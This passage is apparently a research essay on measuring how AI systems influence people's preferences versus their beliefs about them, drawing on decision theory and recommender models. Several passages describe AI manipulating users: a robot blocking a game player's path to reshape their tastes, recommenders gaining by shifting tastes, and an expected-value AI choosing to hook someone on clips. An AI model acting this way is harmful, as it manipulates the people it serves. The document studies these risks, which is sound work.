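An AI's objective affects which kind of influence is useful to it. If a venue rewards the AI for ticket sales, changing the person's belief is enough. If the AI's reward is the person's enjoyment, case (c) doesn't help it, because the person stays at home with a film. The person has to like jazz and find out that they do.

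Influencing a person's beliefs about their preferences can also lead to a change in the preferences. The remark in case (a) is belief-only influence if the model covers a single evening. But if the remark persuades the person to go every week, the concerts may change their taste, and in a model that covers a whole season the remark would then count as preference influence.

### How tastes move

The split model still needs a rule for how θ changes. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn three effects from psychology into equations for how the preferences of recommender system users change. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, θ, and each item as a list of the same length, v. The user's liking for an item is the sum of the products of matching entries in θ and v, and the user's rating is this liking plus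 random noise.

The first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each time the user sees an item, their preferences move a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ × (v_t − θ_t)

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the assistant plays jazz every evening. Suppose also that the concert's value starts at 2 and approaches 8 as the person's preferences move toward the music, while the film starts at 5 and has nothing in common with jazz. After n evenings, the concert is worth 8 − 6 × 0.9ⁿ and the film is worth 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

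| Evenings of jazz | Liking of concert | Liking of film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 0.6 |

After four evenings the person likes the concert more than the film, but less than they used to like the film. They don't have an option they like as much as they first liked the film until the seventh evening. The equation moves all of the person's preferences towards jazz, which lowers the value of anything unlike jazz, including the film. The evidence for mere exposure doesn't establish this effect, because it is about how much people like the thing they have seen.

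Curmei and colleagues consider that evidence strong and cite a review of 200 studies. Many of the experiments used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In an experiment closer to advertising, people saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional viewing raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. This fits case (c), in which the person pays no attention to the music.

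Hedonic adaptation works against exposure. Excitement and disappointment both fade, and the person returns to a baseline:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ × (baseline − θ_t)

In the studies that Curmei and colleagues review, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and their happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. If the person's baseline liking for the concert is 2, and exposure and adaptation are equally strong, nightly jazz raises it only to 5, the film's starting value. If exposure is ten times stronger than adaptation, liking rises to about 7.5. When the music stops, adaptation brings it back towards 2, so an AI would have to keep playing jazz to make the change last.

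The third effect is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has rewarded them. Here the user compares each item with a weighted average of their past ratings. A pleasant surprise moves their preferences towards the item, a disappointment moves them away, and the size of the shift depends on the size of the surprise. A recommender could therefore make someone like an item more by showing them worse ones first. In simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating produced a cycle. The user grew keener on one kind of item until their expectations caught up, then a small disappointment started a slide into boredom, and eventually something else caught their interest. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycle in the psychological literature and say it may be a weakness of their equation.

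Carroll and colleagues use a simpler rule in an example based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. A player enjoys putting onions in the pot to the degree θ, between 0 and 1, and delivering finished soups to the degree 1 − θ. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each delivery moves it halfway to 0. A player who starts at 0 is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Every soup takes three onions and one delivery, so a player who prefers adding onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximizes the player's enjoyment could therefore block the way to the plates until the player starts adding onions instead.

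A recommender can also score better by shifting users' tastes, even when it isn't rewarded for shifting them. Designers often want high ratings and a varied selection. If tastes are fixed, a standard rule that recommends items more often the higher their predicted rating gives the best trade-off between the two. Curmei and colleagues simulated a variant that recommends only items in the direction the user's preferences have just moved. It did worse than the standard rule when tastes were fixed. When tastes responded to exposure, it achieved both higher ratings and more variety, because it kept users' preferences moving through the range of items. Someone who saw only those two measures would think it was the better recommender.

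Curmei and colleagues have not fitted any of these equations to data from a real system, and they treat seeing an item as the same as consuming it. The users in their model also have no beliefs about their own preferences, since θ and noise determine every rating. Leaving out these beliefs matters less if people rate a concert after hearing it. But if researchers fitted the exposure equation to clicks or ticket sales, someone who had just found out that they had always liked jazz would look like someone whose taste for jazz had grown.

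### Fundamental and derived preferences

Decision theorists have an older distinction that resembles the one between taste and belief. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate it in *Preference Change* with two lottery tickets. A person doesn't care which ticket they get until they learn that the left one is the winner, and then they want that one. Their preference for the left ticket is derived, because it rests on their preference for winning and on what they learned about the ticket. Their preference for winning is fundamental and has not changed.

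Leonard Savage's decision theory separates preferences from beliefs by giving utilities to outcomes and probabilities to states of the world, so a change in either can change a person's choice. Richard Jeffrey's version has a single measure of how desirable it would be for any statement to be true, so it doesn't directly separate fundamental preferences from derived ones. An AI that learns only one number for "going to the concert" doesn't directly separate them either.

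A belief shift about jazz is a derived change, because "jazz suits me" can be treated as a fact about the world that the person is unsure of, and the assistant's remark as information about it. A preference shift is harder to classify. If the outcome is "an evening of jazz", its utility has risen from 2 to 8 and a fundamental preference has changed. If the outcomes are amounts of enjoyment, the person still ranks 8 above 5 and 5 above 2, and only how much they enjoy jazz has changed. Under both descriptions, θ has changed and the person will have a different evening.

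Some economists would use such redescriptions to argue that fundamental preferences never change. Dietrich and List (2010) argue in *Where do preferences come from?* that this can't work in every case. If all changes came from information, people would have to follow Bayes' rule, and could never be moved by a possibility they had previously given no probability. They would also always want to stick to their plans. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he knows that the wine will tempt him once he is inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything about wine there.

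In Dietrich and List's model, a person's preferences change when different properties of the options come to their attention. In their example, a person ranks cakes that are both sweet and healthy first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet. This underlying ranking never changes, but it applies only to the properties the person has in mind. Offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a plain, healthy one, they choose the healthy one if they are thinking about health and the sweet one if they are thinking only about sweetness. An AI that talked only about flavour could therefore reverse their choice without telling them anything they didn't know.

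Whether this is a preference shift depends on what the person notices while eating. If they are still focused on the sweetness, they enjoy the cake more than they otherwise would have, and θ has changed. If they remember their health at the first bite, they enjoy it only as much as they would have anyway. In that case, the AI has changed their choice without changing their taste or their belief about it, and the split model would need an additional variable for attention to describe this.

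### Limits on how far an AI may move a taste

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a constraint called bounded influence, which allows an AI to change people's preferences up to a limit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline policy for comparison. This might be doing very little or, in education, what a human tutor would do.
2. For each time t, work out the average value of θ under the AI's policy and under the baseline.
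3. Measure the distance between the two averages, Δ(t).
4. Require that the distances add up to no more than a budget B over the whole period, and that no single Δ(t) exceeds a limit δ_max.

If θ is the preference parameter alone, the distance Δ correctly separates the two kinds of influence in the jazz example. In case (a), the person's taste is 2 with or without the assistant's remark, so Δ is 0. In cases (b) and (c), it is 8 instead of 2, so Δ is 6.

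One problem with the formula is that it compares averages. Suppose some people would find the concert worth 5, and an AI gives each of them an even chance of coming to love it (8) or dislike it (2). The average is still 5, so Δ is 0, even though everyone's taste has changed. Carroll and colleagues compare whole distributions, so their definition would count this change as influence.

The other problem is that the limit δ_max is meant to control the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the total gap by time t. In the mere-exposure example, the person's liking of the concert rises by 0.6 on the first evening and by less each evening after. With a limit of 1, the assistant would have to stop after one evening, because the gap reaches 1.14 on the second. A limit on speed would apply to the change in the gap from one evening to the next, and would let the music continue.

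Because bounded influence does not cover beliefs, *Constructive Alignment* adds a separate constraint for them. An AI must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs on which people's preferences depend. As written, this covers beliefs about the world, but it could extend to beliefs about one's own taste. One way to measure the error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and its truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose a person's θ is 2, but they think there is a 40% chance that it is 8. Their error is 0.16. If an assistant tells everyone they will love the concert, this person's belief rises to 70% and their error to 0.49, which breaks the rule. The honest test from the last section, which is right 80% of the time, lowers their expected error to 0.12.

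The extended rule would also restrict an AI that changes a person's tastes without their noticing. In case (c), the person's belief that they like jazz stays at 40% while their actual liking for it rises from 2 to 8, so their error rises from 0.16 to 0.36. To comply, the assistant would have to tell them that they may now like jazz.

All of this assumes that someone can measure θ. When nobody can, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the actions that people's preferences lead them to take in a fixed situation. But people act on their beliefs about their preferences. With the noisy choices described in the first section, the remark in case (a) raises the share of people who go to the concert from 35% to 77%, so the measure shows a large influence on preferences even though the remark had none. In case (c) the share stays at 35%, so the measure shows no influence even though everyone's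 taste has gone from 2 to 8.

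## Why one set of choices fits both explanations

When people are unsure of their own tastes, we can't measure an AI's influence on them from their choices alone, however many we observe. Even if we knew what a person would choose from every possible set of options, we could explain those choices by a change in their preferences or by a change in their beliefs about their preferences. The two explanations can be observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same choices.

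### Trading probability against utility

Economists call this the identification problem of expected utility. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states it for a person who is unsure which of several states of the world is the true one. The person gives each state s a probability μ(s), none of them zero. An option f leads to an outcome f(s) in each state. How much the person values an outcome may depend on the state, so u_s stands for their utility function in state s. They choose the option with the highest expected utility:

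value of f = sum over all s of μ(s) × u_s(f(s))

Now take any other set of probabilities, μ̃, again with no zeros. Multiply the utility in each state by the ratio of the old probability to the new one:

ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

No choice changes, because the new probability cancels in every term of the sum:

μ̃(s) × ũ_s(f(s)) = μ̃(s) × (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s(f(s)) = μ(s) × u_s(f(s))

A person's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. If a change in probability is offset by a change in utility, every option keeps its value and the person ranks the options as before. Someone who thinks an event is unlikely but would care about it a great deal therefore behaves like someone who thinks it is likely and would care less.

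Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery, she must think he has only a 10% chance.

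*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) raised this problem for Savage's 1954 decision theory, which infers a person's probabilities from the bets they accept. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2017) retells the case with a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His bets on the operation are a poor guide to what he expects, because he would value money differently as a widower. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

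Jacques Drèze, who noticed the problem in 1961, looked for a solution in cases where people can affect the outcome, as an archer can affect whether he hits a target. Edi Karni and his colleagues instead asked people to rank hypothetical prospects with stated probabilities. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many sets of probabilities fit the same choices and give economic reasons for selecting one of them. Tsakas's method adds questions about a second event in which the person has no separate stake. All of these approaches need more than ordinary choices among bets on the original event.

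### When the uncertain states are the person's own tastes

In the jazz example, the states are the person's possible tastes. After the assistant's remark, the person thinks there is a 70% chance that they like jazz, so their expected liking is 6.2 for the concert and 5 for the film.

Suppose instead that the person's belief stayed at 40% and their preferences changed. The theorem gives the new utilities. In the "likes jazz" state, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, which makes the concert worth 14 and the film 8.75. In the other state, it is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which makes the concert worth 1 and the film 2.5. The expected liking of the concert is then 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.2, and that of the film is 0.4 × 8.75 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 5.

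On this account, someone who likes jazz still prefers the concert and someone who doesn't still prefers the film, but how much the choice matters to them has changed. The gap between the two evenings has grown from 3 to 5.25 for a person who likes jazz, and shrunk from 3 to 1.5 for a person who doesn't. Any belief strictly between 0 and 100% would work equally well with suitable multipliers.

The rival explanation can drop the seemingly contrived assumption that the film's value depends on a taste for jazz, provided the observer sees only choices between the concert and the film. Adding the same amount to every option in one state doesn't change any choice, because the person gets that amount whatever they do. We can therefore subtract 3.75 from both options in the "likes jazz" state and add 2.5 to both in the other. The film is then worth 5 again in both states, and the concert is worth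 10.25 or 3.5. With a belief of 40% that the person likes jazz, the concert's expected liking is still 0.4 × 10.25 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 6.2. The music has simply grown on the person, who would now enjoy the concert more than before in either state but is no surer which state they are in.

A simpler rival explanation is that the person has no uncertainty and knows the concert is worth 6.2 to them. The AI in the first section that assumes people know their tastes reaches this explanation.

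| Explanation | Belief in "likes jazz" | Concert, if they do / don't like jazz | Film, if they do / don't | Expected liking, concert / film | Concert minus film for someone who doesn't like jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 70% | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 6.2 / 5 | −3 |
| Preference shift, both evenings rescaled | 40% | 14 / 1 | 8.75 / 2.5 | 6.2 / 5 | −1.5 |
| Preference shift, film unchanged | 40% | 10.25 / 3.5 | 5 / 5 | 6.2 / 5 | −1.5 |
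| Preference shift, no uncertainty | none needed | 6.2 | 5 | 6.2 / 5 | +1.2 |

The last column shows how the evening turns out for a person in the "doesn't like jazz" state, or for the person who is certain. Both explanations account for the ticket purchase, but they differ on whether it was a mistake.

Some choices can rule out the explanation that the person is certain. Suppose the venue sells a ticket that lets people leave for the film after the first tune, and that one tune is enough to reveal their taste. To someone with a 70% belief and the original utilities, this ticket is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. To someone who is certain of 6.2, it is worth only 6.2, because they would never leave. But the ticket is also worth 7.1 under the other two explanations. With the film unchanged, for example, it is worth 0.4 × 10.25 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.1. So if a person pays extra for this ticket, we can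 tell that they are uncertain, but not whether their belief is 40% or 70%.

### An explanation in which tastes never change

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that economists should use prices and incomes to explain changes in behaviour. So they deny that a month of jazz changes a person's tastes. Music seems to be a counterexample, because the economist Alfred Marshall had observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it.

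Their answer is that people value the appreciation they get from music, rather than the hours they spend on it. The amount of appreciation, M, depends on listening time, t, and on a stock of skill, S, which they call music capital:

M = M(t, S)

Past listening and education build up the skill, and more skill makes each hour of listening more rewarding. The person's utility function, U(M, Z), where Z stands for everything else they enjoy, stays the same throughout. What falls is the cost of a unit of appreciation:

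cost of a unit = w / (extra appreciation from another hour) − A

Here w is the value of an hour of the person's time, and A is the value of the listening time they will save later because listening now adds to their skill.

Suppose that the concert and the film each last two hours, that the person values an hour at £10, and that a unit of enjoyment counts the same wherever it comes from. Ignoring A and ticket prices, each outing costs £20 in time. At first, the person gets 2.2 units of appreciation from an hour of jazz, so the concert gives 4.4 units at £4.55 each. The film gives 5 units at £4 each, so they see the film. After a month of listening to jazz, they get 3.1 units an hour from it. The concert now gives 6.2 units at £3.23 each, so they switch to it, although neither their taste for appreciation nor their beliefs have changed.

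In terms of θ, however, this is a preference shift, because the concert has gone from 4.4 to 6.2. Stigler and Becker can call tastes stable because they define them over appreciation rather than concerts. They acknowledge that the same analysis can be described as exposure raising the marginal utility of time spent on music.

Under A, a young listener has an additional reason to listen to music, because they have more years in which to use the skill. The time people spend on music is more likely to rise with exposure if their demand for appreciation responds strongly to its cost. With a harmful addiction such as heroin, each use instead raises the cost of producing euphoria later. A person whose demand for euphoria responds little to cost will then use more heroin and get less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker say that their general thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge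 it by how useful its explanations are.

They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement leads people to expect more from a product, correctly or not, which lowers its price per unit of expected benefit. Suppose a concert ticket costs £20, leaving out the value of the person's time. An advertisement that raises their expected liking from 4.4 to 6.2 lowers the price per unit from £4.55 to £3.23, the same fall as a month of listening produced. But if their actual liking is 2, they pay £10 per unit. Holding tastes fixed therefore doesn't distinguish false beliefs from real gains in enjoyment, because both lower the price the person acts on.

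Evidence about real listeners has the same ambiguity. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, reports Italian survey data showing that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians are more selective. Making music may have given the musicians the skill to enjoy more of it, or it may have shown them that they already liked more than they thought. The chapter cites theories of both kinds, skill accumulation and learning by consuming. People with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

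### When people may also make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the person always makes the choice they judge best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. To learn the reward function, an AI has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the behaviour it observes.

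Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the result already assumes that the AI knows what they would do in every situation. For someone who goes to every jazz concert, the possibilities include:

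- The person wants to go and does what they want.
- The person wants to stay away and always does the opposite of what they want.
- The person wants nothing at all and goes mechanically.

The last two explanations can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, all three are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Turning "does what they want" into "does the opposite of what they want" only means reversing two signs. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when the person makes mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the comparison assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

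In this framework, the planner includes a person's belief about their own taste. If the assistant's remark misled the person, the concert still has a reward of 2 in their reward function, and their planner contains a mistaken belief of 70%. If they are certain of their taste, the concert has a reward of 6.2, and their planner contains no mistake. Requiring people to maximize expected utility would exclude the person who always does the opposite of what they want, but not the person with a 40% belief and rescaled utilities, who maximizes expected utility perfectly.

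In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. Two explanations fit her call, and they give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand.

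An observer could learn more by examining how Alice reaches her decision, if they knew which parts of the process represent the cards and which represent Bob. They could also watch her play when she knows what Bob is holding. In the jazz example, the observer would watch the person choose once that person knows their own taste. Even then, the observer has to assume that Alice tries to get what she wants.

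Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as an error. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about what someone else is trying to do. An AI with no normative assumptions can't rule out a disastrous misreading. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

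### Assuming that utility does not depend on the state

The usual way around the identification problem is to assume that an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. This excludes the rescaled explanations, because they multiply the value of the same outcome by different amounts in different states. Under this assumption, a dollar is worth the same to the woman in the insurance example whether or not her husband recovers, so she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering.

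The assumption can't apply to the concert, because the states are defined by how much the person would like it, but it could apply to options that have nothing to do with jazz. One such option isn't enough to determine the belief, since the film is worth 5 in both states in the third row of the table. Suppose the person can also spend a quiet night at home, which is worth 0 to them. The adjustment that returned the film to 5 would make the night at home worth −3.75 to someone who likes jazz and 2.5 to someone who doesn't. If the film and the night at home must each be worth the same in both states, the only multiplier that works is 1, and 70% is the only belief that fits.

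To find that 70%, the observer also needs choices whose outcomes depend on the person's taste, such as a choice between two deals. One gives the person the film if they like jazz and a night at home if they don't, which is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The other swaps the outcomes and is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. But nobody can carry out either deal without finding out whether the person likes jazz. If the observer sees only ordinary tickets, the explanation in which the person is certain of 6.2 still fits, even with the film fixed at 5 and the night at home at 0.

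Savage defended the assumption by redescribing the outcomes. "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed" would be different outcomes, and each could have a fixed value. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as getting "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. The same redescription would require the jazz listener to rank an option that gives them a jazz lover's evening even if they don't like jazz.

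Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes another defence, an early view among theorists that the assumption is only a convenient way of dividing choices into tastes and probabilities. On this view, it doesn't matter if the probabilities differ from what the person actually believes, because they predict the person's choices just as well. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting what that person will choose. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert believes, and may not care whether the expert will buy a house.

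A convenient description of a person's beliefs and preferences can fit every choice they make and still be false. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith gives the operation a 50% chance of success and would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms. But the product of probability and utility is twice as large if she lives as if she dies (0.5 to 0.25), so an observer who assumes that he values money equally in both cases will infer that he gives the operation a 67% chance of success.

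In some other cases, the data do reveal a problem with the assumption. If Mr Smith would become more cautious about money after his wife's death, his bets at different stakes can imply contradictory beliefs. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, makes the general point that choices can show whether some description with state-independent utilities fits, but not whether that description is the actual one. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* likewise argues that the standard probabilities may not represent a person's beliefs even when their preferences look state-independent.

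The same error can arise with jazz. Suppose that the person thinks there is a 50% chance that they like jazz, and that the film is worth 6 to people who like jazz and 4 to everyone else, perhaps because of its soundtrack. A night at home is worth 0 to everybody. Multiplying each probability by the film's value gives 0.5 × 6 = 3 for liking jazz and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for not liking it. An observer who assumes that everyone values the film at 5 will conclude that the person thinks there is a 60% chance that they like jazz.

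A venue can forecast ticket sales without knowing which explanation is right, because every explanation in the table gives the same expected likings. An insurer can likewise predict which policies the woman in Tsakas's example will buy without knowing whether she is hopeful. Tsakas notes that ignoring her actual belief is risky when predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer, because that is a different kind of choice and the belief may matter.

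The difference between the two explanations matters to someone judging an AI's influence. Suppose that a month of music left the person's belief at 40% but changed their utilities to those in the second row of the table. An observer who assumes that the film is always worth 5, and a night at home always 0, will report that the person's belief rose to 70%. If the belief changed instead, as in the first section, an observer who assumes that people know their own tastes will make the opposite error and report a preference shift. In both cases, the observer will predict the next choice correctly but be wrong about what the AI did.

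Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of the second error in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. They propose counting an AI as overriding a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to a large loss according to that function. But the size of the loss depends on which explanation the observer adopts. The remark caused the person a loss of 3 if the concert is worth 2 to them, but no loss if it is worth 6.2.

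An AI that is unsure which explanation is right may even have a reason to change people. Suppose it can leave someone with a film worth 5, or get them hooked on a stream of short clips. By the person's original reward function, the clips are worth 2. The AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the person's behaviour after the change would reveal what they really want, in which case the clips are worth 100. The clips' expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9, so an AI that maximizes expected value will choose them, even though it is 95% sure the person would be better off with the film.

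## What choices over time can reveal

A single choice between a film and a concert shows which one a person expects to like more, and a second choice a month later shows whether that expectation has changed. Across a large group, the pattern of changes can help show whether people are learning about their tastes or the tastes themselves are changing. Tastes can drift in a predictable direction, but people who are only learning about a fixed taste can't predict which way they will change their minds.

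### Changing utility and learning about a fixed one

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, model people whose utility changes at random over time. Each person knows their current utility for each option and chooses the option with the highest. The choices look random to an observer, who can't see the utility. In the jazz example, the concert's utility in a given month is how much the person expects to like it, because that is what they act on. The general model lets utility grow, fade or jump, as long as people's past choices don't affect it.

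In one special case, the person has a fixed utility function ũ but doesn't know it. Their utility in month t is their expectation of ũ, given the information F_t that they have by then:

u_t = E[ũ | F_t]

This makes utility a martingale. Next month's utility will be the expectation of ũ given next month's information. Averaging that over everything the person might find out in the meantime gives the expectation based on what they know now:

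E[u_{t+1} | F_t] = E[ E[ũ | F_{t+1}] | F_t ] = E[ũ | F_t] = u_t

After the honest test from earlier, for example, the concert's expected liking rises to 6.36 or falls to 2.86, but it still averages 4.4.

An observer can't distinguish the learning case from the general model using a single month of choices, because differences in utility across a population could reflect either different tastes or different estimates. The martingale property restricts how one month's utility relates to the next, so checking it requires at least two months of choices.

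### Who sticks with their first choice

Frick and colleagues begin with the simple setting in which this month's choice doesn't affect next month's options. There, learners satisfy a condition called consumption inertia. Suppose some people choose option a when b was also available. If they later face a choice between just a and b, at least some of them must choose a again. They expected a to be better, and if every one of them were bound to change their mind, they should have changed it already. Frick and colleagues prove that inertia is the only restriction that learning adds to their model of forward-looking people in this setting. (The proof assumes that there are two options that everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money and less.)

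Suppose a thousand people see the film because they expect to like the concert at 4.4. After the honest test, 440 switch to the concert and 560 stay with the film, so inertia holds. If a month of music instead raises everyone's expected liking to 6.2, all thousand switch.

The condition applies only to pairs of options. Someone unsure whether they prefer jazz or folk might think it equally likely that a jazz concert is worth 8 to them and a folk concert 2, or the reverse. They would choose a mixed bill worth 6, because each of the other concerts has an expected value of 5. Once they know their taste, they will choose the concert worth 8 when all three are on offer. Everyone can therefore abandon the mixed bill without any change in taste.

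Consumption persistence is a different condition. It requires people who chose option a last time to be at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose option b last time. Frick and colleagues prove that this corresponds to a taste that tends to stay near where it was. Persistence neither implies learning nor follows from it, even though it sounds more like what stable tastes should produce.

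Learners can violate it. Suppose 100 people think there is a 30% chance that the concert is worth 8 to them and a 70% chance that it is worth 4. Their expected liking is 5.2, so they go to the concert. Another 100 think there is an 80% chance that it is worth 6 and a 20% chance that it is worth 0. Their expected liking is 4.8, so they see the film. All of them then hear a long broadcast that reveals their taste. If their estimates were sound, about 30 of the first group and 80 of the second will go to the next concert. Most people in each group will have switched, although nobody's taste has changed.

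Choices can also satisfy persistence without inertia. If a month of music gives everyone the same strong taste for jazz, past film-goers and past concert-goers will be equally likely to choose the concert. Inertia fails because nobody stays with the film.

Frick and colleagues illustrate both conditions with customers who choose twice between two brands.

| First purchase | Share of customers | Then buy x | Then buy y |
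|---|---|---|---|
| x | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| y | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Some buyers of each brand buy it again, so inertia holds. Persistence holds too, because buyers of each brand are more likely than buyers of the other to choose it next time (90% against 60% for x, and 40% against 10% for y). These shares fit both customers who are learning about fixed tastes and customers whose tastes are changing slowly. The rise in x's overall share from 80% to 84% isn't evidence that anyone's taste has changed. This table alone could rule out learning only if every buyer of y switched to x.

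Inertia is a weak condition even with more options. Suppose a month of music raises the concert's value to 7 for 44% of people and lowers it to 4 for the other 56%. The average rises from 4.4 to 5.3, so utility isn't a martingale. But 56% of people still choose the film, and the data satisfy inertia. An observer can explain the data as learning by multiplying all the first group's utilities by 0.30 and all the second group's by 1.55. This changes no one's choice, keeps the film's average value at 5, and returns the concert's to 4.4. The observer of a single period had the same problem, because probability and utility can be traded off against each other.

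### Choosing both months in advance

Choices that commit people to a plan prevent this rescaling. When people also choose what will be available to them later, Frick and colleagues identify learners by a condition called stationarity. A learner never commits to *a* now and *b* later if they could have *a* both times or *b* both times. This is because a learner who now expects *a* to be better must also expect it to be better, on average, given next month's information.

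Suppose the venue sells three packages that can't be changed later, and the people in the last example know the odds that the music will change their taste.

| Package | Value to a learner | Value to someone whose taste will change |
|---|---|---|
| Film both months | 10 | 10 |
| Concert both months | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Film now, concert next month | 9.4 | 10.3 |

The learner expects next month's concert to be worth 4.4, the same as this month's, and chooses two films. The other person expects it to be worth 5.3 and chooses the mixed package. Rescaling can't eliminate the difference, because each person compares this month with next month before finding out which group they will be in.

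This test works only if people foresee the change. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant will be playing jazz all month will buy two films, as a learner would, and later wish they hadn't. The model of forward-looking people then fails, because it requires them to correctly predict the range of their future utilities. But this failure shows only that they predicted wrongly, and they might also have mispredicted a taste that stayed the same. A liking for variety could also lead someone to buy the mixed package. The model excludes this with the assumption that the value of next month's outing doesn't depend on what the person did this month.

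Paying to keep options open doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. People want to decide late both when they may learn more about their taste and when their taste may change.

The theorems also assume that the observer knows how often people choose each option from every possible set after every possible history. In practice, people's earlier choices restrict what they can choose next. Frick and colleagues give the example of parents who choose a school and then an after-school programme. One school offers a cheap programme that the other lacks, so nobody sees what parents at that school would have chosen without it. If the school admits children by lottery, the parents who applied and lost can stand in for those who won, because they wanted the same school and were denied the cheap programme at random.

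### When someone has finished learning

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, adds uncertain events in the world to the model and lets the observer see their outcomes. When people are learning their tastes, utility is again a martingale, and Duraj uses this case to compare how fast they learn.

The measure depends on when choices stop being random to the observer. Suppose people with the same history choose among options whose results don't depend on outside events, such as gambles with known odds. If they all make the same choice from every set of such options, apart from ties, they have nothing left to learn about their taste. In Duraj's example, two investors are each unsure how much they dislike risk. The investor whose choices among investments with known odds become predictable first has learned their attitude to risk first.

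In a group, choices can differ even when everyone is certain of their own tastes. If 400 people know they love jazz and 600 know they don't, their choices look predictable only after earlier choices have sorted them by taste. Duraj's definition of becoming certain by a given date requires predictable choices after every history, including histories that reveal nothing, so a group with mixed tastes can't satisfy it. Using the measure also requires assuming that people are learning, because their choices would become predictable too if their tastes changed and then settled.

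Duraj's observer can detect false beliefs about the world by seeing how events turn out. For example, an employer who underrates one group of applicants will reject people who would have done well. For beliefs about a taste, the corresponding outcome is how much the person likes the thing when they experience it, which records of choices don't include.

### Two people with the same information

Much less data can sometimes reveal that preferences differ between situations. Deb and Renou (2021) study people who repeatedly choose between two actions, each of which is right in one state of the world. They all see the same evidence but may need different amounts of it before choosing a given action. Suppose two flatmates read the same reviews, and each goes to a concert if the band seems likely enough to be good. In March only the first goes, so the first needs less convincing. If only the second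 goes in April, either the two had different information from each other or at least one flatmate's preferences changed. Deb and Renou prove that such a reversal is the only pattern that refutes their basic model.

The result applies, for example, to two employers reading the same applications. If only the first employer invites one of the men, and only the second invites one of the women, fixed preferences applied equally to men and women can't explain both decisions. The choices can still make sense if each employer has different standards for men and women, which would suggest discrimination.

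The method depends on shared evidence, but what people know about their own taste for jazz comes largely from private experience. Deb and Renou point out that if people's private information is unrestricted, any set of choices fits the model, even if everyone has the same preferences.

### How far beliefs move

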